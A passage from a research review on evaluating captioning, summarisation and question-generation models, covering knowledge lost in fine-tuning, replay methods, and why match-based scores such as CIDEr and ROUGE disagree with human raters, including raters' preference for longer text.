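- The ordinary cross-entropy loss on COCO captions.
- A keyword loss on web images whose original text mentions one of 120 keywords. The model writes a caption for each image, and the loss is low if the model gives the keyword a high probability somewhere in the caption. A penalty stops it from repeating the name.
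- A distillation loss on the same images, which keeps the model's word probabilities close to those of an ordinarily fine-tuned copy. This copy invents fewer details.

The table gives results on KnowCap's 1,000 test images and on COCO, with CIDEr multiplied by 100.

| Model | Training | Recognition | KnowCap CIDEr | COCO CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFA | None (zero-shot) | 43.8% | 50.0 | 63.2 |
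| OFA | Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.0% | 78.7 | 139.3 |
| OFA | K-Replay | 54.5% | 99.6 | 138.1 |
| BLIP | None (zero-shot) | 32.7% | 58.1 | 97.6 |
| BLIP | Ordinary fine-tuning | 21.9% | 62.7 | 135.6 |
| BLIP | K-Replay | 50.3% | 81.8 | 135.9 |
| GIT | None (zero-shot) | 34.6% | 41.9 | 65.8 |
| GIT | Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.6% | 70.5 | 137.1 |
| GIT | K-Replay | 68.0% | 78.4 | 138.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered recognition accuracy by about 10 points for OFA and BLIP but raised it by 21 points for GIT. Cheng and colleagues think GIT improved because its captions before fine-tuning were very short and left little room for names. If so, recognition accuracy measures the names a model includes in its captions, which may be fewer than it can recognise.

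All three models used more names after K-Replay than they did before fine-tuning or after ordinary fine-tuning. The replay images could have taught them some of these names, so Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 520 pictures from 120 categories absent from the replay data. On these pictures, OFA's recognition rose from 33.7% with ordinary fine-tuning to 52.9% with K-Replay, and BLIP's rose from 25.6% to 47.9%. Both models must have learned most of these names in pretraining.

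It is less clear that an ordinarily fine-tuned model still knows the names. K-Replay starts from the pretrained model and trains on COCO and the replay images together, so it prevents the loss rather than reversing it. A more direct test would be to show the fine-tuned model a picture and ask what the building is called. *What Is a Good Caption?* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of test on general models. Its "know but cannot tell" measure covers facts that a model gives correctly when asked but leaves out of its caption. The paper reports a significant gap between answering and captioning, so a name missing from a caption is poor evidence that the model doesn't know it.

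Several standard remedies for forgetting failed on KnowCap. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, and adapters train a small added layer while leaving most of the model unchanged. OFA's recognition was 30.4% with either method, compared with 34.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. Child-tuning, which trains only a subset of the weights, gave 33.8%. A simpler method related to EWC raised recognition to 37.2% but lowered CIDEr by 8 points. Cheng and colleagues argue that limiting changes to the weights doesn't single out the ability one wants to keep. Another explanation is that models learn from COCO's captions to leave names out, so any method that learns the captions' style well will also learn this.

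Replaying the pretraining data didn't work either. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the keyword task with ordinary training on the original web text, recognition was 33.6%, so the gain came from rewarding the model for using the name.

### Which scores show the loss

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, K-Replay raises the share of OFA's KnowCap captions that name things from 34.0% to 54.5%, but lowers its COCO score by 1.2 points. It raises BLIP's COCO score by 0.3 points and GIT's by 1.4. Someone choosing by COCO score would therefore have almost no reason to prefer the captioner that names more.

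Including a name in a caption can't raise its COCO score if no reference contains that name. COCO's reference captions are so consistently free of names that *Hypernymization of named entity-rich captions for grounding-based multi-modal pretraining* (2023) uses them as the correct output when it tests a program that replaces names with general words. COCO's pictures also mostly show common objects, so a captioner has few chances to lose points for leaving a name out.

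KnowCap's references do contain the names, and K-Replay beats ordinary fine-tuning there by 20.9 CIDEr points for OFA and 19.1 for BLIP. It benefits from the extra weight CIDEr gives to rare words. The comparison also favours K-Replay somewhat, because Cheng and colleagues chose its best version by validation scores on KnowCap but used the official fine-tuned models unchanged. That choice is unlikely to account for a gap of about 20 points.

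But a match-based score can miss the loss even when the references contain names. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered OFA's recognition by almost 10 points but raised its KnowCap CIDEr by 28.7. KnowCap's annotators followed much the same procedure as COCO's, apart from the keywords, so training on COCO brought the rest of the caption closer to the references, which more than made up for the missing names. Because a single match-based score combines the two effects, evaluators have to count the names separately to see the loss.

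### A smaller loss in a later test

*Beam-Guided Knowledge Replay for Knowledge-Rich Image Captioning using Vision-Language Model* (AlJunaid and Behzad, 2025) repeated the OFA comparison and found almost no forgetting. Recognition fell from 39.8% before fine-tuning to 38.5% after. On the categories missing from the replay data, it fell from 39.2% to 39.0%.

The two studies' baselines differ in ways that are hard to explain. The fine-tuned OFA in the later study scores 134.6 on COCO, close to the 139.3 that Cheng and colleagues report, but only 41.7 on KnowCap, compared with their 78.7. AlJunaid and Behzad don't discuss the discrepancy, so the size of the loss from ordinary fine-tuning remains uncertain, even for this one model.

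The evidence that replay helps is stronger. In the later study, K-Replay raised recognition from 38.5% to 50.4%. AlJunaid and Behzad then replaced greedy decoding with beam search, which keeps several candidate captions and chooses among them, for the captions the model writes for replay images during training. Recognition rose to 63.3%, with a COCO CIDEr of 130.8. Their full system, KRCapVLM, adds an attention layer that relates parts of the image to each other, but this lowered recognition to 58.9%.

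### Training fewer of the weights

Many developers now fine-tune only a small part of a model, to save computing power and in the hope that the model will forget less. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), for example, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. The LLaVA experiments in *Personalizing Multimodal Large Language Models for Image Captioning* show how this affects captions. The table gives CIDEr scores for LLaVA-1.5, with all training done on COCO. VizWiz contains photographs taken by blind people, and TextCaps captions refer to text in the pictures.

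| Training on COCO | COCO | VizWiz | TextCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 53.9 | 41.1 | 43.5 |
| 48 prompt vectors | 96.3 | 49.9 | 51.5 |
| LoRA | 105.7 | 43.9 | 40.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 111.4 | 43.7 | 39.3 |

Full fine-tuning gives the highest score on COCO, but on TextCaps it does worse than no training. The prompt vectors, which leave the model's weights unchanged, raise the TextCaps score by 8 points. Given a picture of a watch, the model with prompt vectors identified a Rolex, while the fully fine-tuned model wrote only that it was a watch. LLaVA-1.6 gained from full fine-tuning on every dataset, probably because its zero-shot captions were so long, but the prompt vectors still did better than full fine-tuning on VizWiz and TextCaps.

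A model can stop using names even when its weights are frozen. For a street scene, zero-shot LLaVA mentioned a Subway sandwich shop, but the version with 48 trained prompt vectors wrote only "A group of people riding bikes on a city street." Training can't have erased the name, because removing the vectors would restore the original model exactly. This is a very clear case of unexpressed knowledge, though it is only one caption.

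LoRA did hardly better than full fine-tuning on VizWiz and TextCaps, and studies of other tasks disagree about how much it helps:

- *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older language model, on several tasks in turn. Performance on earlier tasks fell by 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. But LoRA's final average accuracy was also lower, at 59.5% against 64.5%.
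- *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five other methods that train few weights. LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings.
- *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found about as much forgetting with LoRA as with full fine-tuning. It suggests that the models could already translate, so neither method had to change them much. The same may be true of LLaVA, which could already write captions.

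Part of the disagreement may come from the learning rate. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduces an earlier finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning, but only at the learning rate that is best for the new task. At lower rates, full fine-tuning could learn more and forget less than LoRA.

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fully fine-tuned a language model to use software tools, with two combinations of learning rate and batch size. The model trained with the gentler combination scored 1.03 points lower on tool use but 9.27 points higher on a set of older abilities. A developer who looked only at the new task would have picked the more damaging combination. Choosing a captioner by its COCO score carries the same risk, because that score doesn't measure most of what the model could do before fine-tuning.

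The choice of weights to train also matters. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) taught models five skills in turn, including counting objects and telling the time, and tested them on eight other benchmarks. Training the whole language part of the model raised scores on the new skills by 31.8 points and lowered the other scores by 23.3. Training only its self-attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input, raised scores on the new skills by 24.9 points and lowered the others by 0.6.

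Much of the loss seems to have been a change in writing habits. After learning to count, the fully trained models were more likely to put numbers into ordinary captions, and the larger this shift, the more they lost on other tests. Some lost abilities returned when Zhu and colleagues taught the models the next skill. But a method that prevents such losses won't necessarily preserve names in a COCO captioner, because the model learns from its training data to leave them out.

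Researchers still use replay for other kinds of training. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reasoning Gains* that a vision-language model trained only on mathematical reasoning lost 7% on a perception task. Their method mixes general examples back in and, during training, shifts weight away from goals the model has already reached. With this method, the model did 2% better than before training.

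### Faults that fine-tuning removes

Untuned models also hallucinate, and fine-tuning can correct this. Web text often describes something other than the picture beside it, so a model pretrained on it may add names and events that aren't in the picture. Cheng and colleagues therefore consider fine-tuning indispensable, even though it suppresses some names. They added the distillation loss because rewarding the model for using names brought back some of the hallucination. Without that loss, K-Replay scored lower on the standard metrics.

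In one LLaVA example, the reference describes a poster for a book called "In God I Trust". The zero-shot caption describes the poster as featuring a verse from the Psalms, and quotes the verse. The caption generated with prompt vectors gives the words "In God I Trust". Here fine-tuning replaced a plausible association from pretraining with the words on the poster.

Recognition accuracy counts captions that contain a valid keyword, and an invented detail elsewhere in the caption doesn't lower it. We therefore can't tell from KnowCap whether OFA's zero-shot captions, which scored 43.8% on recognition, were more or less trustworthy overall than the fine-tuned ones.

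### Question generation and human preference

A non-exhaustive search found no study that measures forgetting in question generation. The nearest is *BERTnesia* (2021), which tested how many facts BERT could supply before and after fine-tuning on various tasks. The models trained to answer SQuAD questions forgot the most, though they also learned new facts. Answering questions is a different task from writing them, and a model that writes questions needs stored facts less because the passage contains most of what it must ask about.

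The reversals on EduProbe and HotpotQA don't support this view either, because raters compared small fine-tuned models with much larger prompted ones, not with the same small models before fine-tuning. Nothing suggests that BART could write good questions before it was fine-tuned, so the statements it produced in place of questions aren't evidence of a lost ability.

None of the captioning studies here links forgetting to a measured human preference. Cheng and colleagues, AlJunaid and Behzad, and the LLaVA study all rely on automatic measures and sample captions. Someone looking at holiday photographs would probably rather read "the Grand Canyon" than "a cliff", but none of these studies tested this. A reader might also mind a wrong name more than a missing one.

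Missing names can't explain the best-documented reversals on COCO. In the 2015 challenge and in THumB, raters preferred the captions written by COCO's own annotators, who seldom used such names either.

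## The view that raters reward something other than the task

Raters can also be wrong, although the explanations so far attribute their disagreements with scores to the score or the training. Raters may favour long, polished or elaborate output when the task calls for something short and plain. A score that ranks such output lower would then be right, even if only by accident.

Raters' preference for length can explain a reversal only if it helped the system they preferred and the extra length was useless for the task.

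### Human-like captions and captions that humans like

Vedantam and colleagues asked raters which of two captions was better and, separately, which was more similar to a human-written one, because the captions people like aren't always the most human-like. To measure similarity, they had raters compare the two captions with up to 48 human captions of the same image, one at a time. The caption that raters chose as more similar more often counted as more human-like.

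"Human-like" in this sense means typical. For one photograph of a man fishing, CIDEr ranks 48 human-written captions by their similarity to the rest. "A man is fishing in a canoe on a lake" comes first. The garbled "A man is rowing a man in a river" comes second to last, ahead of "A lone fisherman in a rowboat on an empty lake", which many readers would probably like best of the three.

When choosing the better caption, raters often favoured longer sentences. The people who wrote the human captions were told to describe the scene as others would and to avoid overly descriptive sentences. The raters were asked only to choose the better description, so they could prefer a caption that broke the writers' rules.

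On this dataset, match-based scores predicted raters' choices about as well when raters judged similarity as when they picked the "better" caption. With five references, single-word BLEU agreed with 76% of the similarity choices and 73.4% of the "better" choices. Easy pairs, such as those that include a caption of the wrong image, inflate both figures.

If a publisher wants the typical caption, a fine-tuned captioner may deserve its high CIDEr score even if readers prefer another caption. But this doesn't account for the reversals on COCO. Raters in the 2015 challenge found the human captions more correct than the machine ones as well as more detailed, and correctness matters even to a publisher who wants plain captions.

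### One question about purchasing power

A sample from EduProbe shows why someone might doubt the raters of generated questions. According to the passage, purchasing power parity compares what different currencies can buy, and helps in comparing living standards and estimating productivity. The reference question is "What does purchasing power parity do?" The prompted model, Davinci, instead wrote a 39-word question about how the concept can be "leveraged" to compare living standards and estimate productivity, but also to address global income inequality and promote equitable development.

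This is a poor question for a school pupil. The passage is meant to be the answer but doesn't mention inequality or development. The question also gives away the part the passage does cover. Maity and colleagues wanted questions that make pupils reason, but their examples show that such questions can be short: "What happens if oceans acidify?" and "Why is the Ganges river dolphin blind?"

Given the same hint, the fine-tuned T5 generated "How does purchasing power parity help in economics?" and then repeated the question after the words "Read more about". A teacher could fix this by deleting the repetition, but would have to rewrite Davinci's question. A rater marking grammar would still have to rank Davinci's question higher.

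The rating criteria don't directly penalise Davinci's question for being unsuitable, and it would gain marks for novelty and complexity. Only relevance takes the passage into account, and none of the five criteria covers whether the passage answers the question or whether the question suits the pupil's age. We don't know what marks this question received, because Maity and colleagues report only averages.

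Good grammar may also have raised the relevance marks through a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the marks for separate qualities. T5's grammar and relevance ratings were both lower with the long hint than with the short one, while the teachers' relevance rating was not. T5's poorer grammar may have lowered its relevance rating, though raters may also have considered the repetition irrelevant.

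One sample can't show what Davinci usually wrote, and its ROUGE-L precision has already shown that most of its questions were much shorter. Maity and colleagues capped its output at 50 tokens, so a 39-word question is close to the longest it could produce. Dividing ROUGE-L recall by precision gives a rough estimate of typical length:

$$\frac{\text{output length}}{\text{reference length}}\approx\frac{R}{P}$$

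With the long hint, this ratio is 0.812/0.499, or 1.63, for Davinci and 0.888/0.566, or 1.57, for T5. The references average 7.2 words, which suggests that Davinci's questions are typically about 12 words long and T5's about 11. These estimates will be too low for a model whose questions vary a lot in length, but they are no evidence that Davinci won by writing much longer questions than T5. The two models' ratios are also nearly equal with the short hint and with no hint.

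### What newer models ask

More recent models also write questions of moderate length, but their questions tend to need longer answers. In *Can LLMs Ask Good Questions?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave four models 256 Wikipedia passages, asked for four questions about each, and compared these with human questions from HotpotQA and TriviaQA. A descriptive question asks for a characterisation or an explanation, such as how or why something is the way it is.

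| Questions by | Mean length (words) | Descriptive | Answer length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, TriviaQA | 14.0 | 3.0% | 2.0 |
| People, HotpotQA | 18.0 | 1.5% | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.3 | 29.4% | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 16.7 | 37.1% | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6 | 44.7% | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 23.6 | 27.1% | 7.3 |

Three of the four models wrote slightly shorter questions on average than HotpotQA's annotators. Llama's figure is doubtful, because the paper's appendix lists 18.5 words for the same instruction. All of these average lengths are at least twice that of EduProbe's references, so a model that wrote this way for EduProbe would lose precision on any match-based score.

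The models still preferred descriptive questions when Zhang and colleagues reworded the instruction. The answer lengths are less comparable, because those for the human questions come from answers recorded in the datasets, while those for the models' questions come from answers that GPT-4o wrote and then shortened as far as it could without lowering their rating.

Whether descriptive questions are a fault depends on the task. If the answer must be "within a cloud", a question that asks for an explanation is a mistake. On EduProbe, where answers average 55 words, such a question may be what a teacher wants. A rater who doesn't know what kind of answer the task requires can't judge whether a descriptive question is a fault.

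### Whether raters like length or what it adds

There is good evidence that people tend to choose longer text. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several human preference datasets with this pattern. In one of them, controlling for length substantially changed the ranking of models. Judge models also tend to choose longer text. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models compared summaries of 200 articles, and the longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs. The winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average.

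But longer text often contains more information, and readers may choose it for that reason. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) therefore leaves open whether an unbiased preference would still be related to length.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tried to separate length from quality. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, using instructions about depth, precision and other properties. Practising lawyers who compared two answers chose the higher-quality one 66.9% of the time, but the higher-quality answer was also longer in 99.3% of pairs.

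For 300 comparisons, the researchers therefore replaced the weaker answer with a longer one. If the better answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the replacement had about 2,000. The lawyers who had judged the original pairs then chose again. The share who preferred the better answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues interpret the change with a simple model, in which $L$ is the part of the preference associated with length and $Q$ is the rest:

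$$p_{\text{before}}=0.5+Q+L,\qquad p_{\text{after}}=0.5+Q-L$$

Solving for the two unknowns gives 13.3 percentage points for $L$ and 7.0 for $Q$, so length accounts for about two thirds of the original lead over chance. The model assumes that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else about the answers changed. The longer replacements may also have contained more useful analysis, so $L$ may not be purely bias. Still, length evidently influenced the lawyers in the study, even though they had a median of ten years' experience.

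A study of captions provides evidence against this view. In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) had GPT-4o-mini lengthen COCO captions in two ways. One padded a caption without adding information, so that "There are three girls playing a video game together" became a sentence beginning "In the current situation, there are a total of three girls". The other combined the details from all five reference captions, such as the fact that the girls were using a Nintendo Wii. Thirty people saw images with pairs of captions, and they preferred the detailed captions to padded ones matched for length. Neither readability nor the use of common words explained this preference.

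The two studies are compatible. People can want information and still use length as a rough sign of it, especially in a legal document that takes minutes to read. A caption is short enough for a rater to notice when extra words add nothing. Padding therefore probably fools raters less easily on COCO than in long documents, though thirty people are a small sample.

Raters also sometimes reject long captions. In *RubiCap* (2026), expert annotators found one large model's captions hard to read because they were long and full of nested bullet points. They preferred the captions of a smaller model trained for the task. The instructions in *MONET* (2026) warned raters that long captions may contain invented details, but the longer captions from two recent models still ranked above the shorter ones. Either the warning had little effect or the longer captions were better.

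Style may influence raters' choices independently of length. *Style over Substance* (2026) examined people's choices between descriptions of emotions written by seven systems. A predictor given only the lengths of the descriptions scored 56.1 on a weighted accuracy measure. One given only the system that wrote each description scored 65.5, almost as high as a fine-tuned judge given the text (66.5). People may like the style of certain systems, but a system that writes better descriptions will also win more often, so the result doesn't prove that style misled anyone.

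There is little evidence that length misled raters in the reversals. Davinci's questions were probably about as long as T5's, and editors still preferred GPT-4V's figure captions to the authors' when both averaged about 25 words. On HotpotQA, much of GPT-3.5's lead over the fine-tuned model came from raters' marks for answerability, which is part of the task.

### Rubrics and length limits

One remedy for bad judging is to tell raters what to reward. The THumB rubric deducts points for wordiness, and raters using it still scored human captions above machine captions. A preference for wordy captions therefore probably doesn't explain why raters and match-based scores ranked them differently.

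Rubrics can be less accurate than direct choices. In Yang and colleagues' study, lawyers also scored the legal answers with detailed rubrics written by experts. Their scores put pairs in the intended order only 54.2% of the time, compared with 66.9% for direct choices, and scoring took more than twice as long. The two answers got the same score on any single criterion about three quarters of the time, so the rubrics often missed the difference between them.

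This comparison favours direct choices, because a lawyer who just picked the longer answer would have been right almost every time. Under the simple model, lawyers would have chosen the better answer 57.0% of the time if neither answer had a length advantage. That is close to the rubrics' 54.2%, although the two figures come from different sets of pairs. The researchers didn't repeat the rubric scoring with the longer replacements, so we don't know whether length would have affected the rubric scores too.

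Another remedy is to limit or penalise length, but this can remove useful content. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes attempts to make models of human preference ignore length. These models became less accurate overall and failed more than twice as often on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response.

The wording of a length limit also affects how specific captions are. Kapur and colleagues measured specificity by whether CLIP could use a caption to pick the right image out of 5,000. When they told GPT-4o-mini to be as concise as possible, its captions became shorter and slightly more specific. When they set a limit of 200 characters instead, its captions were less specific than the concise ones, even at the same length. An evaluator who imposes a strict limit may therefore underestimate how well a prompted model can perform.

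### Tests of use

Evaluators can test whether an output does its job instead of asking people which output they like. *CaptionQA* (2025) tests whether a caption can replace its image for answering questions about the image. Lengthening the average caption from 21 words to 317 raised the score by 33.8%, but lengthening it further to 471 words brought the total gain only to 34.2%. So it can be reasonable for raters to prefer more than one short sentence, but usefulness would explain little of a preference for 471 words over 317.

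Raters should judge captions for the use the captions are meant to serve. In *Understanding How Paper Writers Use AI-Generated Captions in Figure Caption Writing* (2025), writers ranked three machine captions by how much each helped them compose their own. Captions without a length limit came first in 50% of the 34 sessions, while those limited to 30 words came last in 44%. Writers can take what is useful from a long draft and delete the rest, but readers of a published caption can't, so these rankings don't show which caption readers would prefer.

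Captions for blind people need a different test because most raters see the image, so they can fill in what a caption leaves out and catch what it gets wrong, which a blind reader cannot do. A better test would have people read the caption without the image, then choose the matching picture or answer questions about the scene. Kapur and colleagues automated the first option with CLIP. When they changed one detail in each of 37 accurate captions to make it false, the correct image's average rank worsened from 17 to 31. The test therefore penalises some invented details, but it also rewards trivial details, such as the colour of a bathroom wall, that may help to identify a photograph but aren't what a blind reader most wants to know.

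The obvious way to test a school question is to have pupils read the passage and answer it. Davinci's question about inequality would probably fail, because the passage doesn't contain the answer. But counting correct answers alone would favour very easy questions, as the automatic score RQUGE seems to have done on HotpotQA. A teacher would also want to know whether pupils who understood the passage did better than those who didn't. Maity and colleagues had three pupils rate the questions, but had no pupils answer them.

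## Whether the disagreement remains when models are compared on equal terms

The prompted models that raters preferred were usually much larger than the fine-tuned ones, and in the SciCap study the prompted model also received a figure as input, while the main model it was compared with did not. To find out what causes a reversal, researchers would have to change one thing at a time and check whether the reversal disappears.

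The table shows what each explanation predicts. The "score gap" is the fine-tuned model's lead on a match-based score, and the "rating gap" is the prompted model's lead in human ratings. A reversal requires both gaps, so it disappears if either one closes.

| Explanation | More references | Prompt imitates reference style | Equal length | Same model before and after fine-tuning | Different rating protocol |
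|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few references | Score gap closes | Score gap narrows | Little change | Score rises, ratings don't | Little change |
| Learned reference style | Score gap closes only if the new writers have other habits | Score gap closes | Score gap narrows | Score rises, ratings don't | Little change |
| Lost abilities | Little change, unless the new references show the loss | Rating gap stays | Little change | Ratings fall | Rating gap grows if raters check for what was lost |
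| Raters' biases | Little change | Rating gap narrows | Rating gap closes, if the bias is for length | Ratings fall if outputs get shorter or plainer | Rating gap closes |
| Faulty scoring rule | Score gap stays | Score gap narrows | Score gap may narrow | Score rises even for bad outputs | Little change |

Several explanations can be true at once. Separating the effect of missing references from that of learned style requires extra references from people with different writing habits, which COCO's 40 captions per image don't provide.

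### News summaries with a set number of sentences

The best-known comparison that controls for any of this is *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022), which tested three systems on 100 CNN articles and 100 BBC articles. BRIO was a leading fine-tuned summariser, with one version trained on CNN and Daily Mail summaries and another on XSum, a dataset of BBC articles. GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) was given only an instruction to summarise the article in three sentences for CNN or one for the BBC, and it wrote the requested number of sentences 98% of the time. T0 was also prompted, but its earlier training had included standard summarisation datasets.

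Three people judged each article's summaries, picking the best and the worst, with ties allowed, based on what they would like to see when browsing the web. The shares below reflect majority votes. The word counts are sentences per summary multiplied by words per sentence.

| Source | System | Best | Worst | Words | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | BRIO (fine-tuned) | 36% | 24% | 58 | 31.4 |
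| CNN | T0 | 8% | 67% | 40 | 28.5 |
| CNN | GPT-3 (prompted) | 58% | 9% | 68 | 24.7 |
| BBC | BRIO (fine-tuned) | 20% | 56% | 20 | 41.0 |
| BBC | T0 | 30% | 29% | 20 | 35.8 |
| BBC | GPT-3 (prompted) | 57% | 15% | 28 | 20.6 |

Both groups of raters clearly preferred GPT-3, although its ROUGE-L was about 7 points below BRIO's on CNN articles and 20 points below on BBC articles. However, all three raters picked GPT-3 as best for less than 30% of articles.

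The votes and the scores are based on different articles. Goyal and colleagues collected the judged articles between March and June 2022, so that GPT-3 was unlikely to have seen them in training, but they computed ROUGE on 500 older articles from each dataset. Gaps of 7 and 20 points seem unlikely to vanish on newer articles, but nobody measured ROUGE on those.

Summaries with the same number of sentences still differed in length. GPT-3 wrote longer sentences, and its BBC summaries were 37% longer than BRIO's. Goyal and colleagues therefore checked whether GPT-3 won more votes on articles where the length gap between its summary and the next best system's was larger. The correlation was 0.17 for CNN and 0.02 for the BBC. This is decent evidence that raters didn't favor summaries in proportion to their extra length, but it can't rule out a length bias. If nearly every GPT-3 summary was a little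 longer and raters favored the longer summary by the same amount regardless of the gap, GPT-3 would gain votes across the articles and the correlation would still be near zero.

On the BBC articles, raters had a better reason to dislike BRIO. XSum uses the first sentence of each article as the reference summary and the rest as the text to be summarized, so a reference can contain facts that the text doesn't. BRIO produced very poor summaries for about 30% of the articles. Goyal and colleagues identified these summaries by hand and tried to replace them with better ones, but raters who chose BRIO as the worst still often cited false or misleading information in its summaries.

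T0 provides the clearest evidence that models score higher when they have learned the references' style. On the three datasets included in its training, it scored between 4 and 15 ROUGE-L points above GPT-3. On Newsroom, the only dataset not included, it scored 0.8 points below GPT-3. T0's size can't explain this change, because the same model was used on all four datasets. The datasets differ in other ways, but we would expect this pattern if much of the score gap comes from having seen the references' style.

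GPT-3 may also have had an advantage. Goyal and colleagues note that OpenAI might have trained it on people's preferences between summaries. If so, GPT-3 had learned to write summaries that raters like, much as BRIO had learned to write ones that resemble the references.

Results on summaries are only partial evidence about questions and captions. CNN's references are the bullet points that ran beside the articles, and XSum's are the articles' first sentences. Neither was written as a model answer to the instruction "summarise this article", whereas annotators wrote SQuAD's questions and COCO's captions specifically for those datasets. A summariser also has to choose what matters from several hundred words, and readers can reasonably disagree about that. A question that must fit a given answer is easier to check, so personal preference affects ratings less and a fine-tuned model has more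 to gain from learning the task.

### Changing what raters are asked

Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, show how much the result can depend on the question raters are asked. They compared Flan-T5, StableLM and GPT-4 summaries of 100 articles from each of three news datasets. Raters ranked the summaries first overall, then for someone monitoring world events, by how well they captured the main details, and by how few unnecessary details they contained.

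On CNN and Daily Mail articles, raters preferred StableLM's summary to GPT-4's only 21% of the time overall, but 76% of the time when asked about main details. Both answers are valid, because a summary can cover more and still be worse to read. A researcher who ran only one of these surveys could have reported a reversal that would not have appeared in the other.

Three pairs of models, three datasets and four questions make 36 settings. Shaib and colleagues counted how often each automatic method picked the same winner as the raters:

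| Method | Same winner as raters |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (shared single words) | 78% |
| GPT-4, given the raters' instructions | 78% |
| BERTScore | 56% |
| G-Eval (a prompted judge model) | 44% |

Guessing would give 50%, so BERTScore did barely better than chance and G-Eval did worse. ROUGE-1 did surprisingly well for the simplest method on the list. The percentages are rough, because the 36 settings reuse the same summaries and aren't independent. All three summarisers were prompted models, so none had just been fine-tuned on the dataset that supplied the references. ROUGE-1's result is therefore compatible with its failure in Goyal and colleagues' study. Matching words may rank systems tolerably as long as none of them has trained on the references.

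### One model before and after fine-tuning

*QGEval* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) evaluates generated questions with both match-based scores and human ratings, and some of its comparisons hold the model fixed. Fourteen systems wrote questions for 200 passages with given answers, half from SQuAD and half from HotpotQA. Two sizes of Flan-T5 were each tested twice, once prompted with eight examples and once fine-tuned on each dataset with LoRA. Three graduate students rated every question from 1 to 3 on seven criteria, without knowing which system had written it. The table shows three of the criteria and the mean of all seven.

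| Writer | BLEU | Fluent | Concise | Fits the answer | Mean of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters, few-shot | 0.098 | 2.975 | 2.985 | 2.193 | 2.784 |
| The same, fine-tuned | 0.160 | 2.913 | 2.880 | 2.667 | 2.857 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion parameters, few-shot | 0.110 | 2.987 | 2.990 | 2.432 | 2.841 |
| The same, fine-tuned | 0.169 | 2.938 | 2.907 | 2.678 | 2.867 |
| T5-large, fine-tuned | 0.177 | 2.978 | 2.907 | 2.720 | 2.894 |
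| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0.076 | 2.995 | 2.913 | 2.157 | 2.825 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.067 | 2.983 | 2.943 | 2.723 | 2.918 |
| References | 1.000 | 2.968 | 2.998 | 2.768 | 2.916 |

Fine-tuning raised BLEU by more than half for both sizes of Flan-T5, and their mean human ratings rose too. So when each model was compared with and without fine-tuning, BLEU and human ratings moved in the same direction overall.

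Almost all of the improvement in ratings came from one criterion, whether the given answer really answers the question. On average across the other six criteria, the smaller model's rating rose by 0.006 after fine-tuning and the larger model's fell by 0.010. Fine-tuning trained both models to write questions that fit the given answer, which prompting had achieved less successfully, but otherwise barely changed the quality of their questions.

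On fluency and conciseness, the scores and the ratings did disagree, because raters judged both models less fluent and less concise after fine-tuning while their BLEU rose. Fu and colleagues report significance tests for two of these four drops, fluency for the larger model (p = 0.015) and conciseness for the smaller one (p = 0.0007). The annotators' reference questions were rated the most concise, so the models can't have become wordy simply by copying them. Some of the wordy questions in the paper copy whole sentences from the passage before asking anything.

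Zero-shot GPT-4 shows the familiar reversal in ranking. It has the lowest BLEU of any system but a higher mean rating than every fine-tuned one, though the best fine-tuned model is only 0.023 behind on a three-point scale. Both Flan-T5 models had higher mean ratings with fine-tuning than without it, so GPT-4's lead doesn't suggest that fine-tuning made the other models worse. GPT-4 is a stronger model that follows the instruction about the answer without extra training.

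Raters scored GPT-3.5 below every fine-tuned model on fit to the answer. Its mean over all seven criteria is also below that of every fine-tuned model, so the human ratings agree with BLEU. Without fit to the answer, its mean over the other six is 2.936, above every fine-tuned model (2.924 at most), and the ratings disagree with BLEU. That lead is tiny, but dropping one criterion was enough to move GPT-3.5 from below all the fine-tuned models to above them. This matters for EduProbe, whose five criteria also left out fit to the answer.

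Most of these ratings were 3, which makes it hard to tell good systems apart. The raters also revised their ratings in a second round, partly by discussing disagreements, so their final agreement overstates how well they would agree independently. That agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure), was 0.43 for fluency and 0.80 for fit to the answer.

### When training examples make questions worse

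In another study, fine-tuning lowered the quality of a model's questions. In *PIRLS Category-specific Question Generation for Reading Comprehension*, Poon, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out to generate Chinese reading questions of the four kinds used in PIRLS, an international test of children's reading. The four kinds range from finding a stated fact to evaluating how the author wrote the text. The researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model 50 passages and asked for one question of each kind. Two assessors judged each question independently, and an expert settled disagreements.

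| Model | Usable as written | Usable after minor changes | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, zero-shot | 78.5% | 17.5% | 4% |
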